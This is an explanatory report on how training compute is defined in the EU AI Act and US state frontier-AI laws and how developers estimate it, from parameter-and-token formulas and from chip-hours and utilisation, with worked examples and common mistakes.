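# Measuring and verifying training compute for regulatory reporting

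## What training compute is and which laws use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each set a threshold for it. A developer whose model passes a threshold takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, publishing a safety framework or reporting serious incidents. Developers therefore need to calculate their training compute, and others may want to check the result.

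### Operations, speed and the stages of training

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. A FLOP total is the number of operations performed, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is the speed of a chip. People easily confuse the two, partly because writers use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for both. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

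The same arithmetic shows the scale of the legal thresholds. Ten A100s running at peak speed for a year perform roughly 10^23 FLOP, a thousand perform 10^25, and ten thousand perform 10^26. Real training achieves only a share of peak speed, called utilisation, so a developer needs more chips or more time than this.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. The input is text split into tokens, which are often parts of words. In the forward pass, the computer runs text through the model, multiplying and adding layer by layer, to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the actual next token and expresses the error as one number, the loss. In the backward pass, the computer works back from the loss through the layers to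 calculate how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The software then adjusts the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch of text. These repeated passes account for almost all the operations in a training run. Using a finished model to answer a question requires only the forward pass.

The rest of this report uses an invented model, called "the example model". It has a mixture-of-experts design, which splits the weights into groups and sends each token through only some of the groups. Each token uses 70 billion weights, called the active parameters. The developer trained the model on 18 trillion tokens, each of which required a forward and a backward pass through the active parameters.

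That run over 18 trillion tokens is pre-training, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a huge body of data. Post-training comes afterwards and includes fine-tuning on smaller, chosen sets of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the model's weights to favour the attempts that score well.

Legislators in all four jurisdictions decided to count post-training compute towards their legal thresholds, although Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave it out. They argued that the known statistical relations between compute and performance rest on pre-training compute alone, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the total (about 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of). Downstream developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and re-measuring its compute each time would be impractical.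 However, Heim and Koessler accept that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, which is a fairly strong reason for regulators to care about it. The 1 per cent figure is also out of date, because developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning.

### Why legislators chose this number

Regulators can use training compute to identify potentially powerful models before release, because developers reserve chips months ahead and can estimate the total before the run begins. Recital 112 of the EU AI Act relies on this. Compute also rises with cost, so a high enough threshold reaches only organisations that can pay for very large runs and spares small firms and most universities. Compute has also correlated with capability. Researchers have found regular relations, known as scaling laws, between the compute used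 to train a model and how well the model predicts its data, and better prediction has tended to bring better performance on tasks. The European Commission notes in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one figure, which providers can estimate without great difficulty.

The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and compute does not measure danger. Training methods improve, so a given level of ability takes less compute each year, while a threshold in a statute stays the same. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute only as a first filter, and to choose a model's safeguards based on tests of its capabilities.

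### The laws and their wording

Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations to American regulation in October 2023. It required companies to notify the federal government of models trained with more operations than that and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

State legislators kept the number. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois followed with similar acts. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, repeat almost word for word the definitions in the California statute, archived in AGORA's *California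 SB 53* (2025).

| Law | Threshold | What counts, in the official wording | Who must act | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (Article 53). Applies since 2 August 2025 | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Indicative only | "the amount of computational resources used to train the model" (guidelines) | The provider: whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content |
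| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (Articles 51, 52 and 55). Applies since 2 August 2025 | More than 10^25 FLOP. Creates a presumption | "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" (Article 51(2)) | The provider | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53. In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" | "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" | Frontier developers (compute test alone) and large frontier developers (also over $500 million in annual revenue) | All: a transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days. Large: also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
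| New York RAISE Act, as amended. In force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also a disclosure statement, renewed every two years |
| Illinois SB 315. In force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | Incident reports within 72 hours. Large: a yearly disclosure statement from 2027, a safety framework and yearly independent audit from 2028 |

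The two European thresholds differ in legal weight. The 10^23 figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, while the Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality, without a number of operations. The Commission chose the amount of compute that developers typically use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still be one. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

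Article 51(2) itself sets the threshold at 10^25. A model above it counts as having "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so as posing systemic risk. The provider may contest this under Article 52(2), but it carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on other criteria.

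Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, helps clarify what "cumulative" covers. It includes compute used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has generated. A recital guides interpretation but does not create duties of its own. The Commission sets out the detailed counting rules in an annex to its guidelines.

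The state definitions differ from the European one. They include integer operations, whereas the European text mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the state definitions by training in a whole-number format. They name reinforcement learning, which recital 111 covers only through its general wording, and do not mention synthetic data. They also set no cut-off at deployment, so "any subsequent" fine-tuning by the developer counts.

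The states also differ, to a smaller degree, on when a company becomes a frontier developer. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, "or intends to use", enough computing power to meet the test, so a company can qualify on the first day of a large run. The Illinois definition lacks the words "or intends to use". It covers a person who "initiates the training of" a frontier model, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so it is less clear whether a developer qualifies halfway through a run.

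New York's RAISE Act first used compute costs to decide which companies were large enough to regulate. It covered those that spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 replacing this test with California's revenue test. Outsiders can determine a company's revenue much more easily than its spending on a single training run. The amendment kept the law's compute threshold, which is harder to check than revenue.

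Pre-training the example model took far more than 10^23 FLOP, so its provider should expect Europe's general-purpose rules to apply. The model is well below 10^26 FLOP, so none of the state laws covers it. But its pre-training compute is only somewhat below 10^25 FLOP, so whether the European presumption of systemic risk applies will depend on how much other computation the definitions require the provider to add.

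### Who has to disclose the figure

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that requires developers to report their training compute. Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP or when the provider learns that it will. The notification should contain the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (the Commission's example is 2.3 × 10^25), and describe the estimation method. The provider need not publish the figure. Providers of smaller general-purpose models don't have to notify the Commission, but Annex XI requires them to record the computational resources used for training in their technical documentation, which they must produce if the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, requests it. Providers of some open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt from that documentation.

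In California, New York and Illinois, a developer uses its training compute figure only to decide whether the law applies to it. All three states require transparency reports that cover such things as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not compute. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file disclosure statements covering identity, addresses, ownership and contacts. Compute is not a required item in these statements, but officials in both states may ask for more information in them, which could include compute.

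That would still leave a gap, because only a developer that already accepts that the law covers it will file a statement or commission the yearly audit in Illinois. A company that calculates 9 × 10^25 operations files nothing under these laws and shows its calculation to nobody, even if its count is wrong.

California's legislators seem to have had some sense of the problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under them. Besides receiving notifications, the European Commission has had powers since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

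### How many models pass the thresholds

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, had identified just over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, little more than two years after GPT-4, the first of them. Many of the compute figures are Epoch's own estimates because the developers had not published any. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. These are 90 per cent intervals, and their width suggests how hard it is to predict a regulator's caseload two years ahead.

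Heim and Koessler put growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months, and other developers follow as chips become cheaper. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold within months.

This has led to pressure to raise the threshold, which the Commission can change on its own initiative through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on an update, and France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)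 reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but by April the Commission had still not committed to a change. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026, but the amendments listed in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) concern matters such as deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on "nudifier" apps, not the compute thresholds. No delegated act on the threshold appears to have followed, so providers should still use 10^25.

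## Estimating compute from the model's architecture and data

A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, usually with the formula C = 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token), and D is the number of tokens the model will process. This is called an architecture-based estimate, or a parameter-based estimate in some sources.

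### Where the six comes from

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying large grids of weights by the numbers that represent the text. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight for each token. The number of weights in a single layer is the number of inputs times the number of outputs, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the number of operations at about twice that. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs therefore has 4.2 million weights and takes 8.4 million operations per token. The computer also adds a constant to each output and applies a simple function to the result, but here those steps take only about 8,000 operations, or 0.1 per cent of the total.

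The backward pass takes about four operations per weight. At each layer, the computer calculates how the loss would change with each weight and how it would change with each number that entered the layer. It needs the second result to continue to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass through that layer, which is two per weight.

The backward pass takes roughly, not exactly, twice as much compute as the forward pass. The first layer has no earlier layer, so the computer can skip the second of the backward pass's two calculations there. Adjusting the weights also takes some arithmetic, and Epoch AI estimates that with very small batches this can raise the ratio to three. Developers of large models adjust the weights only once per large batch of tokens, so the adjustment adds negligible compute per token.

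Two operations forward and four backward make six per weight per token. For the example model, that is 6 × 70 billion = 420 billion operations for each token, and over the whole of pre-training:

C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) = 7.56 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about three-quarters of the European threshold for systemic risk. It leaves 2.44 × 10^24 FLOP for everything else the provider has to count. If the developer had used 24 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion, pre-training alone would have passed 10^25 FLOP.

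In its guidelines, the European Commission defines the architecture-based estimate more generally, as the number of full passes multiplied by the number of operations in each. A full pass is one forward and one backward pass. The Commission offers the short formula, which it writes as 6PD, only as an approximation for "some dense" large language models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so the Commission can define P as the total number of parameters. If the short formula doesn't fit a model, the provider should count the operations using the general definition.

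To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Recalculating all of them adds a second forward pass, so the chips perform eight operations per weight instead of six. The Commission allows providers to leave the recalculation out of their estimate, so the formula stays at 6ND.

### The Commission's examples and repeated data

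To justify its 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, the Commission estimated the compute of eight small models, which it does not name. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Model A is therefore slightly below the threshold. Model C has less than a sixth as many parameters (600 million), but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. Developers usually advertise parameter counts, which are a poor guide to compute without the token count.

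Model G shows what to do when a developer uses the same data more than once. It has 2.6 billion parameters, and its developer had only 61 billion tokens but went through them 164 times. Each complete run through the data is called an epoch. The computer does as much work on a token the 164th time as it did the first time, so D is 61 billion × 164, or about 10 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (2.6 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP

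The Commission prints this as 1.5 × 10^23, apparently dropping the last digit instead of rounding. Either way, Model G is above the threshold.

### Weights that do less work, or none

In a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters, because the computer performs no operations with the groups of weights that a token skips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the rules for its database of models, uses this count. So does *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a report by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. The JRC report applies the same reasoning to a finer kind of sparsity, in which the developer sets half the weights in each small block to zero and uses chips that can skip them. Only the non-zero weights count, which halves the estimate.

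A language model starts by looking up each token in an embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. The lookup takes no multiplication, so including the table's weights in N makes the compute estimate too high, unless the model also uses the table to calculate its output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 2,000 numbers for each, the table holds 200 million weights. In a model with one billion weights in total, including them would make the estimate 25 per cent too high. In models as large as the example model, the table is too small a share of the weights to matter.

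Frozen weights need a different correction. A developer may keep part of an existing model fixed while training new parts, for example to add the ability to handle images. The computer still runs the forward pass through the frozen weights and carries the error back through them to reach the new parts, but it doesn't calculate how to change them, which saves two of the six operations per weight. Erben and colleagues give the formula as (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D. Here "active" has to mean "in training", because if it meant "in use", the formula would still count six operations per weight for a model with every weight frozen.

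If a developer later trained 10 billion of the example model's 70 billion active parameters and froze the other 60 billion, each token would take 2 × 10 billion + 4 × 70 billion = 300 billion operations. The plain formula, which assumes all the weights are in training, would give 420 billion, which is 40 per cent too high. The correction can be larger if the frozen weights are at the input end of the model, with no weights in training before them. The backward pass can then stop before it reaches them, so each frozen weight needs only the two operations per token of the forward pass.

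### Images and audio

Many image models use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The number of operations therefore depends on the size of the image as well as the number of weights, so an estimate of two operations per weight is far too low.

An example in an Epoch AI article has a convolutional layer with 16 filters, each with 5 × 5 × 5 weights, that moves in steps of two across a 400 × 400 image. The layer has 2,000 weights, each used at 200 × 200 = 40,000 positions, so one forward pass takes 2 × 2,000 × 40,000 = 160 million operations. Counting each weight only once would give 4,000. The article gives a total of about 10^12, which is 6,400 times too high, because the calculation uses the image's height and width where the article's table of formulas correctly uses the filter's. The formula for convolutional layers in Epoch AI's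 later *Estimation* has the same error, so the earlier article's table is the better source for estimating an image model's compute.

The Commission avoided the problem with its one image model, Model B, by estimating from chip hours.

The simple formula works better for models that cut an image into patches, or a recording into short slices, and process each piece like a token of text. The developer must include those pieces in D. If a model has separate parts for text, images and sound, an image patch may pass through only some of the model's weights, so the developer must calculate compute for each part using its own N and D, then add the results.

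### Attention over long inputs

The formula also leaves out some of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others in its input. For every token, the model calculates how relevant each earlier token is and then mixes in information from them. These calculations multiply values computed from the tokens by each other instead of by weights, so a count based on weights misses them. The compute they need per token grows with the length of the input.

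The size of the omission depends on the input length, L, and the model's width, d, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. A standard layer has about 12d^2 weights, so its forward pass takes about 24d^2 operations per token. Relating a token to one earlier token takes about 4d operations. A token has L/2 earlier tokens on average, so attention adds about 2Ld operations per token. Dividing this by 24d^2 gives L/(12d), the proportion by which 6ND is too low. Including the backward pass triples both quantities, so the proportion stays the same.

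Erben and colleagues tested the simple formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. Most of its training inputs were about 8,000 tokens long, but about 5 per cent of the training used inputs of 131,000 tokens. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of 6 to 7 per cent. The L/12d rule gives nearly the same difference. At the model's width of roughly 16,000, attention adds about 4 per cent for the shorter inputs and 68 per cent for the longer ones, or about 7 per cent overall.

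An error of that size is harmless for most purposes and well within the 30 per cent margin that the Commission allows. Erben and colleagues recommend 6ND for each phase of training in most cases, but a detailed calculation if a developer trains mainly on inputs longer than about 100,000 tokens. For smaller models, the correction matters at shorter input lengths because the models are narrower. With a width of 4,000 and inputs of 131,000 tokens throughout training, attention would add about 270 per cent to the 6ND estimate, so 6ND would give little more than a quarter of the true total.

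The Commission's test for when attention is negligible seems to contain a mistake. According to a footnote in the guidelines, the simple formula is safe if the number of parameters is much larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. The derivation above leads to the same comparison, but with the model's width instead of its number of parameters. Practically every model passes the test as written, because one-twelfth of 131,000 tokens is about 11,000, and even Model C has 600 million parameters. A provider that trains on long inputs should use the width.

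The example model's developer used short inputs, so the model's total stays at 7.56 × 10^24 FLOP. If the model needed the same correction as Llama 3.1 405B, its total would rise by about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the difference between the current total and 10^25.

### Why numerical precision makes no difference

Computers can store a number in 32 bits, 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but each halving typically lets the same chip perform twice as many operations per second. Developers therefore use the shortest format that still trains a good model, and many combine several formats in one run.

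The Commission tells providers to count all operations equally regardless of precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 32-bit one. Epoch AI also applies no multiplier for precision, and it reports integer operations where a model used those instead of floating-point operations.

The main argument for this rule is that, according to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit numbers with the same number of operations. If regulators counted a 16-bit operation as half a 32-bit one, a developer could halve its reported compute by switching to 16-bit numbers and get almost the same model, which would make the threshold a worse proxy for capability.

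The rule also simplifies the architecture-based estimate, since 6ND does not include the number format. A developer needs to know the format only when estimating from chips and hours, because a chip's peak speed depends on it.

### One-bit models and the 0.16ND formula

One suggestion in the same JRC report does not fit this rule. Erben and colleagues suggest that the formula could fall from 6ND to as little as 0.16ND for large models that use BitNet, a design in which each weight is either +1 or −1. Multiplying by +1 or −1 only keeps or flips a number's sign, so the computer can replace multiplications with additions and subtractions.

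Erben and colleagues derived the 0.16 figure from energy use. For a model with 30 billion parameters, they took published estimates of the energy that the arithmetic requires, which were 7.66 units for an ordinary 16-bit model and 0.20 for BitNet. The ratio is 38.3, and 6 divided by 38.3 is about 0.16. But this shows only that BitNet's operations use less energy, and the Commission's rule counts such operations in full. An 8-bit multiplication also takes less energy than a 16-bit one, and nobody counts it as less than a full operation. In their annex, Erben and colleagues recommend counting all operations equally regardless of precision. In a footnote, they also describe 0.16ND as a formula for inference (running a finished model), although the 6 they started from includes the backward pass.

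Counting the operations gives a much higher total, about 4ND. The forward pass takes one addition or subtraction per weight per token, which is already six times the supposed total for training. Carrying the error back through the weights takes about one more. Working out how to change the weights still takes a multiplication and an addition, because neither of the numbers involved is limited to +1 and −1. The total rises to about 6ND if the chips treat +1 and −1 like any other numbers and multiply by them.

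For a one-bit model with the example model's size and data, 4ND gives about 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP and 0.16ND gives 2.0 × 10^23. A provider that used the lower coefficient could train the model on almost 900 trillion tokens before its estimate reached 10^25. In the same passage, Erben and colleagues sensibly advise developers of such models to calculate the operations actually performed, and that calculation will not give 0.16ND.

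Some of a one-bit model's additions may be on whole numbers. These count under the state laws, but it is not clear from the Commission's rule on precision whether they count towards the European threshold, so a cautious provider would include them.

### Common mistakes

Some profilers (programs that measure a model's operations) halve the estimate by counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Chips usually perform the pair as a single instruction, but chip specifications and 6ND count it as two operations. Epoch AI found that profilers can also be very inaccurate because they miss some types of operation entirely. Another error is to count only the forward pass, which gives a third of the right answer.

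Using total instead of active parameters multiplies the estimate by the ratio of total to active parameters. If a mixture-of-experts model has ten times as many parameters in total as it uses for each token, the estimate will be ten times too high. If the example model had more than about 93 billion parameters in total, only a third more than its active count, the mistaken estimate would exceed 10^25, and its provider would notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model even though pre-training had not reached the threshold. The mistake is easy to make because the Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, and a reader can overlook the word "dense".

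Counting unique tokens instead of processed tokens is worse for a regulator, because it makes the estimate too low by a factor equal to the number of epochs. For Model G, entering 61 billion tokens instead of 10 trillion would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 164 times too low and less than 1 per cent of the threshold that the model passes. The opposite mistake is to multiply by the number of epochs when D already includes the repeats. D can also be wrong if a developer counts training examples instead of tokens, since one example may be thousands of tokens long.

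It is safer to calculate D by multiplying the number of tokens in each batch by the number of batches in the run than to take it from the size of the dataset, because developers often repeat their best sources several times and use only part of others. Epoch AI does this for the original 2017 transformer model, whose developers used batches of 25,000 tokens and 300,000 training steps. D is therefore 7.5 billion tokens, including any repeats.

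## Estimating compute from chips and hours, and comparing the two estimates

A developer can also estimate training compute from the chips it used and how long it used them. This hardware-based estimate multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

In the European Commission's version, N is the number of chips (in 6ND, it is the number of parameters), L is the time they were in use, in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak that training achieves. The developer can take N and L from its cluster's records or a cloud provider's bill, and H from the manufacturer's datasheet. Most of the difficulty comes from U, which the developer has to measure or assume.

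Before a run, the developer can rearrange the formula to estimate how long the run will take. Suppose the example model's developer uses Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, at 40 per cent utilisation. Each chip then does about 3.96 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Dividing 7.56 × 10^24 FLOP by that speed gives 1.91 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 5.3 million chip-hours, which would take 27 days on 8,192 chips.

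Developers usually publish chip-hours, and it is easy to forget to convert the hours to seconds. In the annex to their JRC report, Erben and colleagues multiply peak FLOP/s by "Training Hours" without converting. Taken literally, their formula would give 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP for the example model, which is 3,600 times too low.

### Measuring utilisation

Chips don't reach their peak speed in training because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and because some calculations can't start until others finish. Erben and colleagues estimate that language model training usually runs at 20 to 60 per cent of peak speed. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30 per cent for a large language model if no better figure is available. Its examples range from 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) to 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA.

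A developer can measure model FLOP utilisation (MFU) by counting the tokens that the cluster processes each second. The example model's cluster would process about 7.7 million tokens per second. At 420 billion operations per token, that is 3.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 40 per cent of the 8.10 × 10^18 FLOP/s peak speed of 8,192 H100s.

MFU is calculated from the architecture-based estimate. If the developer uses it as U in C = N × L × H × U, the chips, the time and the peak cancel out, leaving operations per token times tokens, which is 6ND again. The two estimates will then agree even if the developer has the wrong number of parameters. The hardware method is an independent check only if U comes from another source, such as an earlier run of a similar model. Otherwise, it is more useful to check whether the utilisation implied by the hours and the token count is believable.

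The count of operations per token also varies. Nvidia's benchmark instructions for Llama 3.1 405B use 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for each input of 8,192 tokens, which is 9 per cent more than 6ND gives. Nvidia appears to include attention, and to count each token's attention over the whole input instead of only the earlier tokens. Two developers whose chips run at the same speed could therefore report slightly different utilisation.

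### Choosing the right peak speed

The H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit numbers, according to Nvidia. Datasheets often also list a figure twice as high for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips zero weights. Epoch AI warns that an asterisk may be the only sign that a figure is for sparse arithmetic. Ordinary training doesn't use sparse arithmetic, so the developer should use the lower, dense figure.

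The H100 has the same peak speed, 1,979 trillion operations per second, for sparse 16-bit and dense 8-bit calculations, so the two figures are easy to confuse. Online notes by aarnphm on Llama 3.1 405B give 1,978 trillion as the dense 16-bit peak, double the correct figure. The same mistake would raise the hardware-based estimate for the example model to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold.

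The chip's peak speed also has to match the number format used in training. If the format is unknown, Epoch AI suggests assuming 32-bit numbers for work before 2019 and the fastest 16-bit format for large company models. That advice dates from 2022, and some developers have since moved to 8-bit training.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a mixture of 8-bit and more precise arithmetic to train DeepSeek-V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that in tests on two earlier models, 8-bit training reduced accuracy by less than 0.25 per cent compared with 16-bit training. This supports the Commission's rule of counting all operations equally. DeepSeek used H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export controls. The H800 has slower links between chips (400 gigabytes a second instead of 900) and slower 64-bit arithmetic. Training barely uses 64-bit arithmetic,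 so the H100's peak speeds for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic still apply.

DeepSeek's published figures for pre-training are 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours. The architecture-based estimate is:

C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing the total training compute by the chip-seconds gives an average of 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is 35 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak but 17 per cent of its 8-bit peak, so a utilisation figure means little unless the developer also says which peak it used.

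An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40 per cent utilisation would get 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP with the 16-bit peak and 7.6 × 10^24 with the 8-bit peak. The 8-bit peak is formally the right choice for the 8-bit part of the work, but it gives the worse estimate here because actual utilisation was far below 40 per cent of that peak. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains that the H800 has to keep moving partial 8-bit results out of its multiplication units to rescale them, and that it uses some of its processing units for communication.

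If a chip runs several jobs in different formats, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak for the smallest format. They accept that this may overestimate the total.

### Mistaking a busy chip for a fast one

GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most developers train on) come with monitoring software that displays a percentage called "GPU utilisation". This is the share of time the chip was running any program at all, so a chip that is mostly waiting for its memory can still show a high figure. The Commission describes U in almost the same words, as "the average percentage of GPU utilisation", so a provider could easily report the monitoring software's figure by mistake.

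Enskat and Wiesner (*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, 2026) recorded MFU and the displayed utilisation in almost 3,000 short training runs on six types of chip. With one piece of text at a time, MFU was around 1 per cent, but Nvidia's chips displayed 40 to 55 per cent. With 128 pieces at a time, MFU rose to between 28 and 44 per cent and the displayed figure to nearly 90. An AMD chip displayed 100 per cent throughout because its counter only records whether the chip is active. Each run trained a model of up to 3 billion parameters on a single chip, so the exact numbers may not apply to a large cluster. The two measures would still differ there, and a provider that entered 90 per cent as the MFU for the example model would get 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 7.56 × 10^24.

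Leaving out utilisation is worse. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes the hardware method as chip-days multiplied by peak operations, without mentioning utilisation. For the example model, this would give 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The calculation is still useful as a ceiling. If a run would stay below the threshold even with every chip at full speed, and the rest of the training is negligible, the developer needs no finer estimate.

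### Mixed chips, stoppages and recomputation

If a developer uses several types of chip, the Commission tells it to average their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. A cluster with equal numbers of H100s and A100s (peak 312 trillion FLOP/s) has an average peak of about 650 trillion. This works if both types achieve the same utilisation. If the H100s ran at 35 per cent and the A100s at 50, multiplying the average peak by the average utilisation would give a total 10 per cent too high, since the faster chips had the lower utilisation. It's safer to calculate the compute for each type separately and add the results. The Commission recommends a separate calculation for each period if the number of chips changes during the run.

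Stoppages cause errors when L and U cover different periods. Suppose the example model's developer reserved its cluster for 30 days, but the chips trained for only 27 of them. Combining the 30 days with a utilisation of 40 per cent, measured only while the chips were training, would give 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 11 per cent too high. To correct this, the developer can either use 27 days or lower the utilisation to 36 per cent.

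Large clusters stop often. Meta's account of training Llama 3.1 405B, which Willison quotes in *llama 3 training*, describes chips waiting at the same time while the software saved the model's state or passed data between them. Speed also varied by 1 to 2 per cent during the day because the chips ran slower in the midday heat. Failures seem to matter less than their frequency suggests. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a chip failure every three hours reduced utilisation in this run by about 1 per cent.

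Recomputing the forward pass to save memory can cause a larger error, because providers need to report only six of the eight operations the chips then perform per weight. The Frontier Model Forum argues for excluding the repeated work because it only replaces stored results and does not make the model more capable. An estimate based on MFU already excludes this work, but a measurement of all the operations the chips performed includes it, so the provider has to multiply that measurement by six-eighths, or by a figure closer to one if it recomputed only part of the forward pass.

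For the example model, this correction could determine whether the developer reports a figure above or below the 10^25 threshold. With full recomputation, the chips would perform 1.01 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold, but the pre-training compute that counts would still be 7.56 × 10^24. The chips' measured utilisation would be 53 per cent instead of 40.

### Both methods on Meta's models

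Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published the inputs for both methods. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For the chip-based estimate, Meta reports 30.84 million H100-hours. Lockwood notes in *Llama 3.1* that the developers trained the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, so the correct figure for the H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s.

At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in those hours. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 16 per cent above the simple formula and 8 per cent above the detailed calculation that includes attention. That is close, given that the utilisation figure is a guess. The two architecture-based totals imply utilisation of 35 to 37 per cent. Aarnphm's notes give a slightly higher range, 38 to 43 per cent, which would make sense if those figures exclude stoppages that Meta's total hours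 include.

The notes also describe pre-training as taking about 54 days on 16,000 chips. A cluster of 16,384 chips would use 21 million chip-hours in 54 days and would need 78 days to reach Meta's total. The 54 days probably cover only part of the run, so total chip-hours are a safer input than a reported duration.

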